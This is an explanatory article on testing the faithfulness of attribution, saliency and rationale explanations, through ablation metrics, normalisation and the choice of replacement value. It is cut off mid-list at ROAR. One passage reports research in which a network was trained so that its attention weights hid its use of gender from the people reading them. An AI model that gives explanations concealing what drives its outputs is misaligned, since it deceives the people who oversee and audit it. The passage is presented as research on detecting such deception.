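# Measuring whether an explanation matches the inputs that drive a model's decision

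## What does it mean for an explanation to match a model's decision?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, a biography or a frame of a video game, into an output, such as a label or a move. Modern models do this using millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so researchers have developed methods for explaining individual outputs. Many of these explanations are claims that certain parts of the input mattered. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. It doesn't depend on whether the output is correct or whether the explanation looks reasonable.

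*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other an older type of model built on Fisher vectors, which summarise an image statistically. Both did well on the category "horse". For individual photographs, the researchers computed a heat map that coloured each pixel by how much it contributed to the "horse" score. The neural network's map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag.

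Read as a statement about the model, the second classifier's map implies that its score for "horse" depends on the tag. An experimenter can test this by cutting the tag out. If the score stayed the same, the map would be wrong about the model. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the Fisher-vector classifier's score dropped markedly, while the neural network's hardly changed. They then pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher-vector classifier had correctly labelled "car", and the label changed to "horse".

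### Attributions, saliency maps and rationales

An attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a number meant to represent how much it contributed to an output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as a vector φ(f, x), for a model f and an input x. A saliency map is an attribution over the pixels of an image, shown as a heat map. A rationale is a subset of the inputs, without weights, offered as the reason for the output, such as seven words of a film review. People often make a rationale from an attribution by keeping the few features with the highest numbers.

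Attributions come mostly from three families of methods:

- Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change if each feature changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied this to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), using the size of the derivative of the class score at each pixel.
- Perturbation methods alter part of the input and record how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of a game frame at a time.
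- Shapley-value methods, which come from the theory of cooperative games, add the features one by one in every possible order and credit each feature with the average change in the output when it joins.

Perturbation, gradient and Shapley methods can give different answers about the same prediction even when each is computed correctly. Take a model with two features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the output f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 1 if at least one feature is present. Suppose both are present. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so a perturbation method that removes one feature at a time gives both a score of zero. The gradients are also zero, since they are 1 − x₂ for x₁ and 1 − x₁ for x₂. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature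 one half.

Such differences are common in practice. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. At least some of those explanations must mislead a reader who takes them all as answers to the same question.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

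Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that earlier work had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. The map that highlighted the source tag was faithful, as far as the two edits could show, but quite implausible, because people don't recognise a horse by a source tag.

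The opposite case is more worrying. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues deliberately built an example in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019). They trained a network to tell from a short biography whether its subject was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They made gender a useful clue by cutting the numbers of female surgeons and male physicians in the data to a tenth. The network's attention layer gave each word a weight before combining the words, and researchers often present such weights as an explanation. After ordinary training, words that reveal gender received 50.3% of the weight, and accuracy was 96.4%. A network trained without those words reached 93.3%.

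Pruthi and colleagues then penalised the network during training for any attention on the gender words. The weight on those words fell below 0.1% and accuracy held steady, so the network was still getting the information. One route was the network's recurrent connections, which carry information from a word to its neighbours before the attention layer assigns any weights. In a related task, identifying gender from pronouns, such a network still classified over 99% of cases correctly when the researchers set its attention on the pronouns to zero after training.

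Three graduate students saw fifty biographies from each version, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original highlights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They still gave the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the originals. Three readers is a small sample, and the accuracy figures don't show how many of the fifty predictions depended on gender. But the manipulated highlights kept the readers from suspecting that the model used gender.

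Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even better-informed people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they would already have to know how the model reached its output, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Human annotations of the "right" evidence can't test faithfulness either, for a related reason. An outline drawn around the horse in an image records what a classifier ought to use, but an explanation must also be faithful when the classifier uses something else or gets the answer wrong.

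Measuring whether an explanation helps people do their jobs better doesn't show whether it matches the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

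Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts to the training data, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the label. Training objectives that pushed the saliency map towards the clothing raised the share of attribution falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer matched the label by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with the background masked out raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. So most of the improvement in the maps came without a matching improvement in what the model used. With language models, the explanation is often written in prose, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such explanations persuasive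 even when the model's answer was wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation must leave out some of the process it describes, so there will always be an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This makes faithfulness a quantity to measure, but leaves open what the measurement should compare.

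### States, actions and values

An explanation also has to explain a particular output. Even with an image classifier, it can be unclear what to explain. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions, and that researchers have not agreed which one a saliency map should answer. The problem is worse for systems trained by reinforcement learning, because they produce several quantities with different meanings.

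In reinforcement learning an agent learns by acting. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The standard definitions, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for the first four, run as follows:

- The policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may name a single action or give each action a probability.
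- The return is the total reward the agent collects from a state onward. It is usually discounted: a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value, where γ is a number slightly below 1.
- The state-value, V(s), is the return expected from state s under the policy.
- The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
- The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It isolates what the action itself adds.

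In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose moving left now will break a brick worth 10 points one step later, waiting will break it two steps later, and the game then ends. With γ = 0.9, the Q-value of moving left is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the Q-value of waiting is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the policy moves left two times in three and otherwise waits, the state-value is ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 8.1 = 8.7. The advantage of each action is its Q-value minus the state-value, which is 0.3 for moving left and −0.6 for waiting.

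Both Q-values are large because the brick will break either way, and only the gap between them affects the choice. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Q-values of a trained Breakout network also generally differed little between actions, and spread apart mainly when a falling ball was low enough for the paddle to matter. An input can therefore be important to how good the situation is without affecting which action is best. Greydanus and colleagues computed separate maps for their agents' policies and value estimates, and the bright regions were often in quite different places. In Breakout, the policy map came to centre on the ball and paddle during training, while the value map highlighted a corner of the wall where the agent would tunnel through.

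### Testing an explanation without an answer key

A photograph of a horse has a correct label but usually no correct attribution to check an explanation against, because the model's parameters don't record which inputs drove its decision. *CAuSE* (2025), which presents a system for explaining classifiers in words, describes this problem as the lack of an oracle that would give access to the classifier's actual reasoning, which could then be compared directly with the explanation.

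To check an explanation, researchers can build a model for which they know some of the relevant inputs. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames, which encoded the move an expert agent would make. They trained some agents to copy the expert with these hints, and trained control agents with random values in the same pixels. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed, with the hint pixels bright for the agents that had real hints. This setup establishes that the hints were worth using, but not which other inputs the agents used. An agent could also use the ball, and in some frames the maps highlighted both.

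For an ordinary model, the tester has to turn the explanation into a prediction about how the output will respond to a changed input. The tester measures that response with a score, which for a classifier is typically the probability of the class the model originally chose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) specifies that this class stays fixed while the input changes. If the explanation is faithful, changing the inputs it ranks highest should move the score more than changing the ones it ranks lowest.

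Ablation removes an input, in practice by replacing it with something else, such as black, blur or noise. Cutting the source tag out of the horse picture was an ablation. The test is easy to run on any model, but it has two weaknesses. First, the result can depend on what else the tester removes. In the two-feature model above, removing either feature alone has no effect, but removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. Second, replacing part of an image can create a picture unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the picture is strange, whether or not the missing part mattered.

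Counterfactual change means setting an input to a different realistic value and checking whether the decision changes. The tagged Ferrari comes close to this, since photographs with source tags exist. The input stays within the range the model was trained for, but the tester needs a way to produce realistic alternatives and learns only about the ones tried. With a loan application, ablation might blank out the applicant's income, while a counterfactual test would replace it with another realistic income. The two tests can give different results, because a model might respond sharply to a blank but not at all to an extra thousand dollars.

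Games make realistic changes easier, because an experimenter can alter the game itself and have it render the new frame. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* with a Breakout agent whose saliency map was bright over a tunnel in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the bright region should have followed the tunnel when they moved it. They mirrored the bricks from left to right, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle, and the pattern did not carry over in either case. The general claim about tunnels therefore failed, though the original map might still have been accurate about the pixels of the original frame.

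## How does removing inputs score an explanation?

Ablation metrics differ in which inputs the tester removes together and in how the model's responses become a single number. Those choices can reverse the result, as a model with three features shows:

s(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5·x₃

Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when removed. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), which scores 1.5. The features x₁ and x₂ are redundant, like the pair in the earlier two-feature model, and x₃ adds 0.5 whether or not they are present.

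| Features removed | Score left | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | 1.5 | 0 |
| x₃ alone | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| x₃ and one of the other two | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 1.5 |

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores for saliency maps. The deletion score takes five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
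2. Record the model's probability for the class it predicted.
3. Replace the next few pixels in the ranking with a constant value and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until none of the original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A small area is good, since it means the probability fell early. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. If h₀, h₁, …, hₙ are the scores recorded over n equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives the area as

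area = (1/n) · Σₖ₌₁ⁿ (hₖ₋₁ + hₖ) / 2

In the three-feature model, x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, which leaves three orders to compare:

| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.917 | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.917 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.5, 1, 1, 0 | 0.917 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.917 |
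| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 | 1.083 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.083 |

The order x₁, x₃, x₂ has the worst deletion score and the best insertion score. Restoring x₁ and then x₃ brings the model's score back to the full 1.5, because x₂ adds nothing more. Removing the same two features still leaves a score of 1, because x₂ stays in place until the last step.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the two scores to test their own method, also called RISE. It covers random parts of an image thousands of times and gives each pixel a value based on the class probability when that pixel was visible. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, they compared it with three other methods for a network called ResNet50:

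| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered copies of the image | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations and gradients | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window, which covers one square at a time | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE also came first on both scores for a second network. The comparison didn't include a random ranking of pixels, so it doesn't show how much any of these maps improved on chance. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) included a random baseline, which had an insertion score of 0.233 on one of the paper's four networks. On that network, RISE scored 0.546, but covering one patch at a time scored 0.154 and multiplying each pixel by its gradient scored 0.194, both below the random baseline.

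The first few steps strongly affect both areas. The images in these steps are close to the original during deletion, but close to the blank or blurred starting image during insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) both prefer deletion for this reason. *Making Sense of Dependence* also found that sharply concentrated maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore a little of every part of the image early on. Both papers introduce attribution methods that compare better with RISE on deletion than on insertion, so preferring deletion favors their own methods. But sharpness affects the two scores differently, which is a good reason to report both.

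Researchers also choose when to stop removing inputs. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies remove every pixel, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%. In the three-feature model, stopping after one removal gives a better score to the order that begins with x₃, since removing x₁ first has no effect. Removing all three features gives the orders x₃, x₁, x₂ and x₁, x₂, x₃ the same score.

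### Area over the perturbation curve

The deletion score has an older relative. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, measured the area above the falling curve instead of the area below it. They called this the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩

Here f is the classifier's score, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals in order of importance, L is the number of removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the images. A higher AOPC is better. In the three-feature model, the order x₁, x₂, x₃ produces falls of 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.5, which average 0.625. The order x₃, x₁, x₂ also averages 0.625, and x₁, x₃, x₂ averages 0.5. When the tester removes everything and uses the same replacement values, AOPC and the deletion area always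 rank two explanations of an input the same way.

Samek and colleagues stopped much earlier. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the top 100 squares, about 15.7% of the image, with random values. They repeated this ten times on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and compared every method with a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, did best on all three collections. Several of the researchers had helped invent it, but they argue that the test doesn't depend on the method's assumptions.

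The result can depend heavily on the images, as Samek and colleagues found with gradient maps. On MIT Places, a collection of scenes that resembled the network's training data, gradient maps did better than a random order, at least in the early steps. On SUN397, another collection of scenes, gradient maps for the same network did worse than random. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the SUN397 images being unlike the training images, so that the gradients described the network in a region where it had not learned properly. They also found that every method's lead over the random order was smaller on both collections than on photographs of single objects. In a cluttered scene almost any square contains some evidence, so even a perfect map can beat a random order by less.

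### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A rationale has no ranking inside it, so there is no curve to draw. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, scored a rationale r by removing it from the text x and by keeping nothing else:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability of the class j that the model predicted from the full text, and x∖r is the text without the rationale. If the rationale contains what drove the prediction, comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the rationale should lower the probability of j, and sufficiency should be low, because the rationale alone should keep that probability about the same. Either score can be negative, which means the model became more confident in j after losing part of the text.

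The same subtractions work on the score of the three-feature model:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {x₃} | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| {x₁, x₃} | 0.5 | 0 |
| {x₁, x₂, x₃} | 1.5 | 0 |

{x₃} scores better than {x₁} on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, because x₁ and x₂ are redundant. Keeping only x₁ preserves 1.0 of the original 1.5, so x₁ is sufficient for most of the score. But removing x₁ does not change the score, because x₂ replaces its contribution. No other input can replace x₃, so removing it lowers the score, but x₃ contributes only 0.5.

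If every feature contributed separately to the score, the two metrics would always agree. Comprehensiveness would be the sum of the contributions inside the rationale, and sufficiency the sum of those outside it. Their total would be the same for every rationale, so a rationale that did better on one metric would also do better on the other. For instance, in the model x₁ + 0.5·x₃, {x₁} beats {x₃} on both. Disagreement between the metrics is therefore evidence that the features interact.

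As the last row of the table shows, offering the whole input as the rationale gives the best possible result on both metrics, even though it explains nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length of the rationales they make from attributions, keeping as many words as people marked on average for that dataset. They also compute an AOPC version of each metric, which averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

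They used the AOPC versions to compare attribution methods on the same trained models, with random scores as a reference. The results for three tasks were:

| Task and metric | Attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Fact checking, comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Fact checking, sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
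| Comparing two sentences, comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| Comparing two sentences, sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

On fact checking, choosing words by attention scored almost the same as choosing them at random, and on the sentence task it scored worse than random on sufficiency. Yet on film reviews, attention agreed more closely than LIME with the words people had marked, which is another case where plausibility and faithfulness differ. LIME's strong results call for some caution because, like RISE, it builds its attributions from the model's responses to altered inputs, so it resembles the tests more closely than attention does.

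### Infidelity and sensitivity-n

Curves and rationales use only the order of an attribution. Multiplying the top feature's number by a thousand would leave all the scores above unchanged. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a metric that tests the numbers themselves. If an attribution gives each feature's contribution, then adding up the numbers for the removed features should predict how far the score falls. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

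INFD(φ) = E_I [ ( Iᵀφ − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )² ]

The tester draws the vector I at random from a chosen distribution and subtracts it from the input. E_I is the average over those draws, and a lower score means a better explanation. Removing x₁ from (1, 1, 1) means I = (1, 0, 0), so Iᵀφ is the attribution of x₁.

For the three-feature model, removing one feature at a time gives the attribution (0, 0, 0.5). The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because x₁ and x₂ share the credit equally, as in the two-feature model, and x₃ always adds 0.5. For single removals, (0, 0, 0.5) predicts every fall in the score exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley values predict a fall of 0.5 each time, which is wrong for x₁ and x₂, so their infidelity is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.167. Removing all three features at once lowers the score by 1.5. The Shapley values predict this exactly, while (0, 0, 0.5) predicts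 a fall of only 0.5.

| Number of features removed together | Infidelity of (0, 0, 0.5) | Infidelity of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0 | 0.167 |
| two | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| three | 1 | 0 |

Giving equal weight to the six possible removals of one or two features produces a tie at 0.167. Adding any weight for removing all three features puts the Shapley values ahead.

Yeh and colleagues proved that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on how the tester changes the input. If the tester removes one feature at a time, it is the attribution computed from those same removals. If the tester changes one feature by a tiny amount, it is the gradient. With a particular weighting over subsets of features, it is the Shapley values. They present this as a way to unify the methods and design new ones, but it also means that the tester's choice of distribution over changes largely determines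 which method scores best. The tester therefore needs a reason for that choice that doesn't come from the method under test. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. Shanklin and colleagues showed that infidelity can also rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to either of the two rationale metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

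Infidelity extends an earlier idea. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, defined a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution has it if, for every set S containing exactly n features,

Σᵢ∈S φᵢ = s(x) − s(x with the features in S set to 0)

In the three-feature model, sensitivity-1 requires φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 0, while sensitivity-2 requires φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, so no attribution can satisfy both. One number per feature cannot show that x₁ and x₂ matter together but not separately. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they studied satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only when the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

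Exact agreement is usually impossible, so they measured the correlation between the summed attributions and the falls in the score. For each value of n they drew 100 random sets of features, and they averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset. The correlation can change greatly with n. In the three-feature model, the attributions (0, 0, 0.5) have a correlation of 1 for single removals. For pairs, they predict falls of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, while the actual falls are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the correlation is −1. The Shapley values have no defined correlation in this model because they are all equal, so their sums don't vary for a given n. Correlation also ignores scale. Doubling every attribution would leave it unchanged but would change the infidelity.

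In every experiment Ancona and colleagues ran on real networks, the attributions from removing one feature at a time became steadily less accurate as n grew. In their example of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that this method ranked highest had more effect at first, but after about 20 removals, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had more. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual one. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and their correlations were close to 1 for almost every n, which indicates that each word contributed nearly independently of the others.

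### The sum check

When n is the total number of features, there is only one set to test, and sensitivity-n reduces to a single equation:

Σᵢ φᵢ = s(x) − s(x₀)

where x₀ is the input with everything removed. Researchers usually call this property completeness. It sounds like a demanding test, since the attributions must account for the entire output, but several methods pass it automatically. In the Shapley calculation, adding the features one by one takes the score from s(x₀) to s(x), so the changes along the way add up to the difference in every order, and so do their averages. Integrated gradients adds up the changes along a continuous line between the same two points. Neither result says anything about whether the right features got the credit.

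Wrong attributions can pass the sum check just as easily. In the three-feature model, the numbers must add up to 1.5. The attribution (0, 0, 1.5) passes, although x₃ contributes only 0.5, and (100, −99, 0.5) passes too. Spreading the missing amount over the features makes any attribution pass. For example, (0, 0, 0.5) is short by 1.0, and adding a third to each number gives (0.333, 0.333, 0.833). The new attribution passes, but the change raises infidelity for single removals from 0 to 0.111.

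A failed sum check can still reveal that a method was applied to the wrong kind of network or that the code has a mistake. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, is meant to satisfy completeness. Ancona and colleagues found that it doesn't when a network multiplies features together, as many recurrent networks do, and that its attributions were then no longer meaningful.

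### Comparing scores between models

Researchers also use ablation scores to compare models, for example to claim that a new training procedure makes a model's explanations more faithful. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC scores between models, and they argue that such comparisons are unreliable.

They begin with two linear models of four features, all equal to 1:

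f₁(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂(x) = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and the correct attributions are the coefficients. Edin and colleagues compute comprehensiveness by removing the features one at a time, from most to least important, and averaging the total fall in output after each removal. For f₁ the falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.9. Both explanations are perfect, and the one for f₂ scores higher only because f₂ depends mostly on one feature.

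Interactions between features can have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues compared two more models, one that needs either feature of a pair and one that needs both. They tried every order of removal, and the scores ranged from 0.325 to 0.6 for the "either" model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the "both" model. So the best explanation of the "either" model scores lower than the worst explanation of the "both" model.

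Their remedy is to measure where a score lies between the lowest and highest values that any order could achieve for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − AOPC_min) / (AOPC_max − AOPC_min)

The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ then both score 1.

Finding the two limits takes the most computation. N features have N! possible orders, which is about 479 million for a text of twelve words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and, after each addition, keeps only the B partial orders with the highest running totals. A second search keeps the lowest. They choose B by doubling it until the limits stop changing.

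One study tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five collections of text. For restaurant and business reviews short enough to try every removal order, the highest achievable score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model but poor for the second.

They measured how much this mattered by comparing rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. For rankings of models by comprehensiveness, the coefficient ranged from 0.25 on news articles to 0.93 on film reviews. For sufficiency, it ranged from 0.43 to 1.0, so the ranking of models did not change on one dataset. Rankings of attribution methods for the same model were more stable, with coefficients between 0.81 and 0.99. Edin and colleagues conclude that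 normalisation is unnecessary for comparing methods on one model and one dataset, but caution that they did not test enough models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

Computing an ordinary AOPC score for a 100-word text takes 100 runs of the model. Beam search with B = 5 takes roughly 50,000 runs, or about a minute on a powerful graphics processor for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The news articles needed B = 1,000, which means about 200 times as many runs for a text of the same length. Edin and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that a narrow search misses important combinations in those articles because some words affect the output only when removed together. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so a researcher can compute them once and reuse them for every method.

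Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer reviews, the best attribution method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another, even though both were trained on the same film reviews. This may be because attribution methods assume features act more independently than they do in the second model.

Normalisation also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. In the three-feature model, every order scores between 0.667 and 0.833 on Edin and colleagues' formula. The order x₁, x₃, x₂ scores 0.667, so its normalised comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible, even though x₁ and x₃ alone produce the model's full score of 1.5.

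## What should take the place of a removed input?

A neural network needs a number in every position of its input, so removing a pixel from an image means replacing its value with another. The result of an ablation therefore depends on both the removed input and the replacement value, which many papers call the baseline.

A model that adds up three pixels shows how much this can matter. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white:

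s(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃

Suppose the image has three pixels, black, grey and white, with values (0, 0.5, 1), and the score is 2.5. Replacing pixel i with the value c lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − c), where xᵢ is the pixel's original value and wᵢ is its weight. If this amount is negative, the score rises.

| Replacement value | Fall for x₁ (black) | Fall for x₂ (grey) | Fall for x₃ (white) |
|---|---|---|---|
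| black (0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| grey (0.5) | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| white (1) | −4 | −1.5 | 0 |

Replacing a pixel with its own colour changes nothing, so when the replacement value is black, x₁ looks irrelevant even though it has the largest weight. Similarly, if a classifier recognises crows by their black feathers, painting the crow black leaves most of the evidence in place.

The opposite error is to record a large drop in performance when little information has been removed. A photograph covered in grey specks is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 network dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%.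 New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images, so the original network must have failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

### How far the ranking depends on the replacement value

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of replacement value affects deletion and insertion scores. They generated 14,000 explanations for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using more than a dozen attribution methods, and scored them with 11 replacement values. Some were single colours, such as black or the dataset's average. Others were random noise, the image's own pixels in shuffled order, or versions of the image with part of its frequency content scrambled.

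The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement value, so a researcher could pick a value that makes a favoured method look best. Picard and colleagues show that this happens even with linear models. If the tester replaces pixels with zero, methods that multiply each pixel by its weight get the best possible deletion score. For a linear model, these include integrated gradients and RISE. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the expected change in the model's output is half the pixel's weight, whatever the pixel's brightness, so they conclude that plain gradients are optimal. However, such noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so reversing the gradient order gives the lowest area under the deletion curve.

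Insertion rankings were much more stable, but for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each intermediate image was to the network by comparing the network's internal activations for that image with those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from steps where it was still close. They argue that insertion, which starts from an image made up entirely of replacement values, mainly favours maps that quickly bring the image closer to the training data, whichever replacement value the tester chose. On a second network, a vision transformer, deletion rankings were just as unstable, and insertion rankings were less stable than on the first.

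Earlier researchers proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent measure, called symmetric relevance gain. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings still changed when they tried replacement values that remove more information.

A good replacement value has to remove information without making the image unlike the training data, and none of the 11 values tested did both well. The values that lowered the network's scores most also pushed the images furthest from the training data. Even when an image consisted only of replacement values, the network often predicted some class with confidence, so these images were not really blank to the network.

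Using a generative model to fill the gap with a realistic substitute does not always escape this trade-off. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An accurate map ranks the snow first, but when the tester removes it, the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's score barely changes, so the accurate map gets a bad result. In another of their examples, one map picked pixels at random and another picked them in a structured pattern, but the generative model rebuilt nearly the same picture from both, so the deletion scores matched.

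Their own remedy is an image designed to be empty from the network's point of view. They search for an image that brings all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that only the fixed bias terms of the last layer contribute to the output. To keep the image from looking too artificial, they describe it by its spatial frequencies, hold the strength of each frequency at the dataset's average, r, and adjust only the phases, φ:

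φ* = argmin ‖ f_ℓ( F⁻¹( r·e^(iφ) ) ) ‖²

Here F⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into an image, and f_ℓ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. The tester then replaces the removed pixels with pixels from this image. These replacements removed more information than the 11 standard values while keeping the pictures closer to the training data.

Part of that advantage follows from how the replacement is constructed. As Picard and colleagues note, an image with zero activations can't be much further from the training data than the training image with the smallest activations. The search may also miss the best image, and it has to be run separately for each network. A better trade-off is a reason to prefer this replacement value, but it doesn't show that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are correct.

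### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues took a different approach, which was to make the damaged images familiar. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
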